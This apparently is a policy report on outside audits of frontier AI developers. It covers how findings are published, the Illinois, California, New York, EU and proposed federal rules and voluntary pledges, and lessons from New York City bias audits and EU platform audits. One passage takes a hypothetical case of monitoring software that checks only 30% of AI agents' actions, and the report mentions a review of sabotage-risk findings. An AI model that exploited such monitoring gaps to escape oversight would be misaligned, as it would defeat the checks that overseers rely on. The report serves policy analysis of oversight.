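One source told Reuters that a company's most valuable secrets often overlap with the information a reviewer needs to judge a model's risk. For example, the amount of computing power used to train a model may help predict how dangerous it will be, but competitors would also want to know that figure. No confidentiality clause can cleanly separate the secrets from the information reviewers need, so someone has to decide each case.

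### Three ways to publish a finding

Suppose an embedded reviewer discovers that a company's monitoring software checks only 30% of its AI agents' actions. Checking the rest would take 4,000 chips, which the company prefers to use for training. The rule for publishing the reviewer's findings would greatly affect what the public learns.

| Rule | What the public might read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
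| Full publication | "The software reads 30% of the agents' actions. Reading the rest would take 4,000 chips." | It helps attackers and competitors |
| Redaction with stated reasons | "The software reads [removed: could help an attacker] of the agents' actions. Our conclusion depends on this figure." | Readers can't check the reason |
| Full report to a regulator, with a public summary | "The company's monitoring has significant gaps." | Readers must trust the regulator as well as the reviewer |

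Cotra argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy safety practices, whose details they mostly learn from public documents because sharing them privately between competitors is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from faster AI development than the companies' employees do, could join the discussion. People could also judge the reviewers, since a lenient one is easier to spot when the evidence appears next to the conclusion.

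Cotra accepts that confidentiality will keep evaluators from publishing everything. While access remains voluntary, a company that expects every embarrassing fact to be published may also show reviewers less, or avoid investigating the risk at all. The public could then learn less under a rule requiring full publication than under one that allowed some redactions.

Redaction with stated reasons is a reasonable compromise, and METR's November reports come fairly close to it. Redaction works best when the reviewer has read the missing text. For a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks in March 2026, METR (2026) received five passages that the public version left out. A reviewer who has read the missing passages can tell readers whether they weaken the company's argument.

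The rule would be stronger if reviewers also had to state whether they agreed with each redaction. "Commercially sensitive" could describe almost anything inside an AI company, and METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. Most redactions could also expire. Knowing the cost of monitoring last year's agents would probably not help a competitor much, but it could help researchers judge whether the company had spent enough.

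A regulator with the full report could act on the 30% figure without attackers learning it. But governments have their own reasons for keeping secrets. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing scheme. The administration had reached an agreement in September with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for the documents. A government that won't release documents about how it tests models may also be reluctant to publish the results.

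The best arrangement would probably combine the last two rules, with a redacted report for the public and a complete copy for a regulator that can reject unjustified redactions. In METR's review of Anthropic, such a regulator could have read the missing evidence and decided whether publishing it would have helped competitors. Contracts alone can't create that power, so legislators would have to, perhaps by extending rules such as the Illinois duty to publish. The regulator would also need staff who could understand the reports.

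## What laws and agreements require of AI developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to make frontier developers hire an outside auditor. California and New York require safety frameworks and incident reports but no audit, and the European Commission can examine a model itself. Two bills would go further than any of these laws. Developers have also signed two pledges about outside checks, but nobody can enforce them. (Older laws, such as New York City's bias-audit law and the EU's Digital Services Act, require audits of hiring tools and large online platforms.)

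### The Illinois audit law

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The Trump administration strongly opposed any state law regulating AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, need an audit. A laboratory that spends billions on training but has little revenue is therefore exempt from the audit requirement, even if its models are just as dangerous.

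The Act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or evading human control. A chatbot that encouraged 60 people to harm themselves in 60 separate conversations probably wouldn't meet this definition.

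The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that becomes large after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The law sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports could appear well after January 2028.

Several law firms describe the audit as a check on compliance with the whole Act. The enrolled text is narrower. It covers only Section 10, under which a large developer must:

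- publish a safety framework on ten topics, including risk thresholds, protection of model weights and the company's internal use of its models, and review it every year
- comply with that framework
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them
- send the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months
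- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework

The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them. The auditor may still learn something about incidents, because the framework must describe how the company responds to them.

The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with Section 10, but the Act doesn't define that phrase. Suppose a framework promises a biology test for every model update, and the company tested 38 of 40. Auditors might disagree about whether that is substantial compliance, especially if one of the two untested updates was the most capable model of the year. The report must also describe any "material deviations" and the reasons for them, so readers may still learn about the two missing tests.

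The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to make people follow the rules. This may be the most useful part of the audit. Even if a framework doesn't cover safety filters, the auditor could report that nobody had the authority to make an engineer repeat the tests after loosening a filter.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other, a term the Act also leaves undefined. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, it couldn't hire Goodfire as its auditor. OpenAI could, even though a competitor would then own part of its auditor. It is less clear whether buying a lot of a developer's products, as Accenture does from Anthropic, counts as a financial interest.

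Illinois requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", though no such standards exist for frontier AI. The auditor does not need a licence. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

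The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read them on site and forbid it to take notes. The Act doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or test a model. An auditor could argue that it can't judge the internal controls without interviews, but the Act's wording gives some support to a company that refuses them.

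Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, as long as it describes what it cut and why. The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General get only the redacted copy, even if they ask for the report. But the Act exempts any unredacted reports they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain some another way, perhaps during an investigation.

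### Whether a bad audit breaks the Illinois law

An adverse audit finding is not itself a violation. Under the penalty clause, the Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement, skips the audit, fails to report a critical safety incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. The clause doesn't mention a failed audit, and no other part of the Act requires the company to follow the auditor's recommendations.

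In practice, though, an unfavorable audit report will often describe conduct that the clause covers. For example, if the auditor finds that the company skipped two tests promised in its framework, the Attorney General can sue over the omission. The state would still have to prove its case in court, possibly after seeing only redacted evidence.

The auditor looks for substantial compliance, but the penalty clause applies to any failure to comply with the framework. The company that tested 38 of 40 updates could therefore pass its audit and still face a penalty, although the size of the penalty depends on how serious the violation was.

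Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The first penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that needs an audit, and roughly the price of one audit at AAL-2. A company that cared only about the immediate cost might therefore skip its first audit. The larger penalty for later violations makes this a poor long-term plan, and customers would presumably suspect that the company was hiding something.

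Developers can follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the Illinois rules if the state has designated it as equivalent. The federal rules would have to include independent audits at least roughly as demanding as those in Illinois.

### How audits dropped out of the California and New York laws

California's SB 1047, a bill that predates the Illinois law, would have required annual third-party audits of frontier developers from January 2026. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, and both houses had passed it by the end of August, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). Much of the Illinois wording, including the review of internal controls and of senior staff's powers, closely follows that bill.

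Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting. The veto also ended the bill's audit requirement, which this objection did not address.

Newsom then set up a working group on frontier models, whose work led to Wiener's next bill, SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A draft from the summer of 2025 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause in September, and Newsom signed the bill the same month. New York legislators also dropped an annual audit from the original RAISE Act before they passed it in June 2025.

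The start date for the audit duty moved from 2026 to 2030, and the duty was then dropped until Illinois brought it back with a start date of 2028. The shortage of auditors may have been one reason for the delays, since a later date would have given them time to develop methods. But firms are unlikely to invest much in auditing frontier developers until someone has to buy the audits.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins report that both use the same computing and revenue thresholds as Illinois. Levi and colleagues give some different figures for New York, which seem to come from the version before its final amendments. Both laws require large developers to publish and follow a framework. They also require all frontier developers to publish reports on new models and disclose critical safety incidents.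 Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, but only 24 hours in either state if the incident poses an imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million in California, and New York's penalties match those in Illinois.

Both laws also require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins point out that each company defines its own commitment, so a vague one would bind it very little. The state could penalise a company for breaking a clear commitment, but would probably learn of the breach only from a whistleblower or the company itself.

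California has since passed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, but they regulate auditors rather than developers.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, and appoint independent experts to do so, but it doesn't require an annual audit of frontier developers. The Commission can evaluate a model when the company's documents don't settle whether the company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, which is a large-scale risk from the most capable models. It can demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including access to the source code.

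These powers go further than the three state laws, because a public authority can test a model without the company's agreement. The Commission can fine a developer for violations such as refusing access, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the company to restrict or withdraw a model. However, the Commission doesn't have to evaluate any particular model, so a developer could go years without an evaluation.

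The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. For models released before 2 August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

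Developers' commitments to use outside evaluators come mainly from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which they can sign to help show that they meet these duties. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks. They can skip this testing if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched properly and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies less reason to help the field grow.

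The code calls for evaluations of models, so a developer could satisfy this part without letting anyone audit its governance. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office, and publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that doesn't sign still has the legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them.

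The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems use a different procedure, called conformity assessment, in which someone checks a product against legal requirements before it goes on sale. For most uses on the high-risk list, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider does this check itself. Providers of biometric systems need an officially approved outside body to do it unless they fully apply the EU's recognised standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through those products' existing checks, which often involve an outside body.

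These rules were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The rules mostly affect companies that build products on frontier models. A recruitment company that uses such a model to rank applicants would have to assess its own product, but this would not lead to an audit of the model's developer.

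### The federal FRONTIER Act bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require two kinds of outside check. A large developer would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework. A very large one would also need a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. These two checks are close to the compliance and adequacy reviews that Homewood and colleagues distinguish.

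The bill counts a developer as large if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For very large developers, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Counting spending is an improvement on the Illinois test because it would cover a developer that trains powerful models but has few customers.

The compliance audit is otherwise similar to the one in Illinois, with two useful additions. The auditor would have an express right of access to personnel and systems as well as documents. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company might no longer be able to pass by making a few easy commitments and keeping them.

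For the adequacy review, the bill treats risk mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Suppose an IVO thinks a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a million deaths, which is 100 expected deaths a year. If the developer predicts that the model's medical research will save 1,000 lives a year, the model seems to pass. Many people would reject that tradeoff, and both numbers are guesses. The Under Secretary could make the test more precise through regulations, but it would still depend heavily on the IVO's judgement.

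The reporting rules are stronger. The IVO would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. It would have seven days to send a new report if it decided an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held, and 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce to an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend the model's use or development. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that a provisional suspension order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding.

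Companies could redact the public version of an IVO's report, but the Under Secretary could read the full text and rule on whether the redactions were justified.

Most violations, including ignoring the audit duty, would cost up to $1 million per day. Breaking an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per day. The federal Attorney General and any state attorneys general who opted in would enforce the rules. The bill itself wouldn't require a company to follow an IVO's recommendations, but the regulations could require this in some cases.

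One weakness of the bill is that the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The Under Secretary must consider improvements in the efficiency of algorithms, but those improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Developers would then have one set of rules, but states could not add stricter audits if the federal ones proved weak.

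The bill has not become law. MLex (2026) reported in September that it hadn't advanced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### California's proposed ASSURE Act

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would amend SB 53. The bill would have the state assign embedded evaluators to large frontier developers, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Unlike in Illinois, developers therefore couldn't choose their own reviewers.

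The bill defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. It would also lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects some technical corrections.

Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the Hugging Face break-in, met SB 53's threshold for reporting. The bill would explicitly cover such incidents and give companies 24 hours to report them, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it.

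California's Attorney General is co-sponsoring the bill, which should help it pass. But a federal law could override it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft of a wider federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would block for three years state laws specifically about developing AI models.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

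1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

This is close to the three lines model with an external auditor added. It is broader than an audit against the company's own framework, because the auditor has to assess whether the controls work. But under the four commitments, the auditor reports its findings to the board, not to the public or a regulator.

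The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Even so, it could produce audits sooner than the Illinois law. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. SpaceX has replaced xAI on the list of companies.

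The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their technical controls, so they may hire auditors before those standards exist. Hiring them early could be useful if the auditors criticise the drafts without helping to write them. The companies have set no date for finishing the first audits, so a company could keep its December promise by signing a contract and then let the auditor do very little.

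The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is vaguer still. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that it commits signatories to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company could therefore decide that outside testing was never appropriate and still claim to comply.

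### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who is covered | Outside check | What the public sees | Start | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Law:** Illinois SB 315 | Audit duty: over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million annual revenue | Annual compliance audit; company picks the auditor | Summary and redacted audit report | January 2027; audits January 2028 | State Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
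| **Law:** California SB 53 | Same thresholds for large developers | None required | Framework and model reports | January 2026 | State Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation |
| **Law:** New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds for large developers | None required | Framework and model reports | January 2027 | State; $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| **Law:** EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Strictest duties: models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Commission may evaluate; outside evaluators under the voluntary code | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | Commission; 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
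| **Law:** EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of listed uses and regulated products | Often self-assessment; approved body for some products | Mostly a public register entry for listed uses | December 2027 and August 2028, as agreed in May 2026 | National authorities; usually up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| **Bill:** FRONTIER Act | Two tiers, by revenue and AI spending | Annual compliance audit; IVO for the top tier | Redacted reports | Audits one year after enactment; IVOs later | Federal and opted-in state attorneys general; usually up to $1 million per day |
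| **Bill:** ASSURE Act | Evaluators: over $100 million a year on frontier research and development | Embedded evaluators assigned by the state | SB 53 disclosures, with additions | Not enacted | California, including by emergency order |
| **Pledge:** White House accord | Six companies | External auditor or evaluator of internal controls | No publication promised | Hire auditor by 31 December 2026 | None |
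| **Pledge:** Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" | No reporting schedule | No deadlines | None |

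## What happened under earlier audit mandates

The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, but two older laws have already produced audits of algorithms. New York City has required yearly audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms.

### The impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the city was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

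The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose a tool advances 100 of 200 men and 45 of 100 women. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss large differences between groups among the top scorers, which matter when an employer interviews only the top 10%. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and for combinations of race and sex.

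Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, at least until someone sued under another law. The idea was that applicants would avoid biased tools and employers would therefore buy fairer ones, but this seems to overestimate how much choice most job seekers have.

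### Why silence wasn't proof

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were hiring in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The study can't show whether the roughly 95% of employers for which the students found no audit were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. An outsider can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. An employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool, may be waiting for an auditor, or may have put the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and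 colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Employers also had a good reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day is about $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. Of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues analysed, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published audits therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

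### What the published audits left out

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In this larger sample, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, which is compatible with the earlier count because each audit contains many ratios. But the researchers also found that the ratios often meant little.

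The most common problem, found in 83% of the audits, was that the race or sex of some applicants was missing. In the earlier example, the tool might also have screened 50 people who didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 150 = 30%, and their impact ratio would be 0.6 instead of 0.9. If the tool selected all 50, the women's rate would be 95 ÷ 150 ≈ 63%. Women would then have the highest selection rate and a ratio of 1, and the men's ratio would fall to about 0.79. In general, if the tool selects *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

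Gerchick and colleagues applied these bounds to the audits that disclosed how much was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the missing applicants won't all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

The law also lets an auditor pool data from several employers and several kinds of job. Suppose a tool advances 60% of white and 30% of Black applicants for engineering jobs, but 30% of white and 60% of Black applicants for warehouse jobs. If each group's applications are split evenly between the two jobs, both pooled rates are 45% and the impact ratio is a perfect 1, although the tool advances one group at twice the rate of the other in each job. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*,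 reports on a Stanford study that found tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

Auditors can use test data when there isn't enough real data, and they did so in 16% of the reports. Some generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so their results don't measure how the tool scores people. Under the city's definition, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, but 54% of the audits included one that did, mostly because auditors chose the comparison group differently.

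Much of this was legal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They could exclude data from certain periods as long as they disclosed the exclusion. Most employers rent their tools, so they and their auditors usually had no access to the vendor's model or training data.

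### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

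Those 32 companies were also the easy cases. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, explains that they came from outside researchers' lists of companies with published audits. A review that starts from such lists can't find an employer that has published nothing.

The department mostly waited for complaints, which hardly ever came. Applicants seldom know that an algorithm was involved, and complaining was hard even for those who did know. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

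The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to check that audits happen every year and to get more technical help. But it declined to set up a process for finding violators without complaints, citing a lack of resources, and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This isn't a strong defence, because nobody could get that evidence without looking for it. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

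The department has since gained a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The department should now have the money and staff to look for employers that should have an audit and don't, although it would still have to find out how each one uses its software.

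### Audits of large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children. Article 37 also requires them to have an independent auditor check their compliance with the Act at least once a year.

The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the auditor can't have recently sold the platform other services related to the audit, and the fee can't depend on the result. Much of the work has gone to large accounting and consulting firms. *Doing Audits Right* (2025), for example, cites EY's audit reports on Pinterest and several Google services.

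An auditor can give one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend specific changes. The platform then has a month to set out how it will make them, or to justify not doing so and say what it will do instead.

In the first round of Digital Services Act (DSA) audits, published in late 2024, 18 of 19 services got a negative result, according to KPMG, which audits platforms itself. This sounds worse than it is because failing one obligation can be enough for a negative opinion overall, and Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations. A platform with an independent 99% chance of meeting each of 100 obligations would have only a 37% chance of meeting them all (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The opinions on individual duties are more informative. In KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services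 Act audit reports* (2026), which covers 21 platforms and two search engines in the second round, content moderation duties drew the most negative opinions.

These results are some evidence against the fear that auditors will approve whatever their clients do. However, it is fairly easy to tell a client that it missed a few requirements, and much harder to reject a decision central to its business.

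Pornhub refuses to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). A paid auditor can therefore reject a company's position without getting the company to change it.

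### Who sets the benchmark

The DSA requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, which is too vague for an auditor to check directly. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that platforms defined their own compliance benchmarks. Suppose a platform must handle complaints in a "timely" manner and defines that as within 60 days. An auditor who accepts this definition will pass the platform even if it takes 59 days. The DSA Observatory still welcomed the publication of these benchmarks, since outsiders can at least object to a bad one.

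Child protection shows how a regulator can help. The European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, too late for the first round of audits. Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now compare their own procedures with the guidelines. Auditors can do the same, and readers can then compare platforms.

Companies also influence audits by how they describe their risks. X is under investigation over whether its chatbot, Grok, generated sexual images of people without their consent. In its 2026 risk assessment, X treated such images mostly as a risk from AI content made elsewhere. An auditor who starts from that assessment could spend a lot of time on other companies' image generators.

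Solarova and Pecher (2026), who examined how auditors checked the rules on profiling minors, recommender systems and targeted advertising, write that little is known about whether the audits ensure compliance. Scott and Jahangir add that the audit reports don't address whether users are safe. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) writes that people had long questioned whether platforms' own data was complete and had asked for someone to verify it. An audit can help verify that data even if it doesn't establish whether users are safe.

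It is also hard to tell what the European Commission has done with the reports. It wrote in its audit rules that independent auditors have "a special role" in assessing compliance early on. But it can also demand information from platforms and open its own investigations, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*. It has fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods, for example, but the fine alone doesn't show whether an audit contributed to it.

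### Which faults could return with AI developers

The DSA will soon apply directly to a frontier developer's main product. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, which brings extra duties. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* gives the end of December as the deadline for meeting them. If the timing matches that of the first designated platforms, the first audit report should appear by early 2028. The report could cover harm to children or illegal content, but it probably won't examine the security of OpenAI's weights or the models the company uses only internally.

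Better drafting could have prevented several of the faults in the two laws, and some faults are more likely than others to affect audits of frontier developers.

| Fault | Rule that could have prevented it | Risk with frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decided privately that the law didn't cover them | Anyone claiming an exemption must file a signed explanation | Lower: there are few developers, and revenue is easy to check |
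| The employer didn't hold the evidence | Put the duty on whoever built the tool | Low, if the law names the developer |
| Audits were scattered, and new ones sometimes overwrote old ones | A permanent public archive kept by the regulator | Moderate: redactions may hide more than bad websites did |
| The law had no pass mark, or companies set their own benchmarks | Official guidelines, ready before the first audit | High: developers write their own safety frameworks |
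| The regulator seldom checked the audits | A duty to repeat a random sample of them | High: few officials could repeat the work |

Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive of audits, a standard format for them, and a ban on overwriting old ones. These rules would cost very little. Whether to set a pass mark is a harder choice. If New York had required a ratio of at least 0.8, employers would have had even more reason to pool their data favourably or hide a bad result, so the city would have needed strict rules on data first.

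Regulators could still struggle to tell which frontier AI developers must be audited. The Illinois audit duty depends partly on training compute, which outsiders can't measure, so a developer just above the threshold could claim to be just below it. But Illinois would have to ask only a handful of companies, while New York City has many thousands of employers.

The New York record is less informative about whether auditors can judge difficult risks. Calculating an impact ratio takes one division, yet auditors did it in different ways. Safety frameworks have no such formula, so auditors' opinions on "substantial compliance" will probably vary more. But a frontier developer can give its auditor access to the model itself, which most New York employers couldn't do.

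The European record shows that auditors will criticise companies that pay them, but without a comparison group like the one in Gujarat, it can't show whether platforms became safer. Platforms also have hundreds of millions of users who may notice when something goes wrong, but if an auditor overlooks a weakness in an AI developer's internal monitoring, the weakness may not become visible until an accident.

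Outsiders found most of the faults in New York's audits because they could read the reports and check the numbers. The Comptroller could then review the same documents and show how few of the faults the city had noticed. Researchers won't be able to check audits this way if AI developers redact the evidence from their audit reports.

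## The legal effect of an audit

An employer in New York can publish a bias audit with terrible results and keep using the audited tool, because the audit has little legal effect beyond informing the public. Legislators can give audits much more weight by letting a company cite a good report when someone sues it, or by forbidding a company to release a model without one.

### From information to permission

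The more an audit decides, the better it has to be. The table runs from the weakest legal effect to the strongest.

| Legal effect | Example | What the audit must be good enough to do | What goes wrong if it is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information for the public | The summary that Illinois developers must publish | State accurately what the auditor checked | Customers trust a company they shouldn't |
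| Evidence for a regulator | Findings that the Illinois Attorney General can follow up | Give specific facts that the state can prove for itself | The regulator investigates the wrong thing, or nothing |
| Evidence of reasonable care in court | California's SB 813, as enacted | Compare the company with a standard that reflects good practice | A careless company looks careful, though the victim can argue otherwise |
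| Safe harbour | Early drafts of SB 813 | Separate careful companies from careless ones before any harm occurs | Victims of a careless company get nothing |
| Condition for release | Anthropic's 2026 proposal for federal law | Detect danger reliably, on time and with few false alarms | A dangerous model gets official approval, or a safe one stays off the market |
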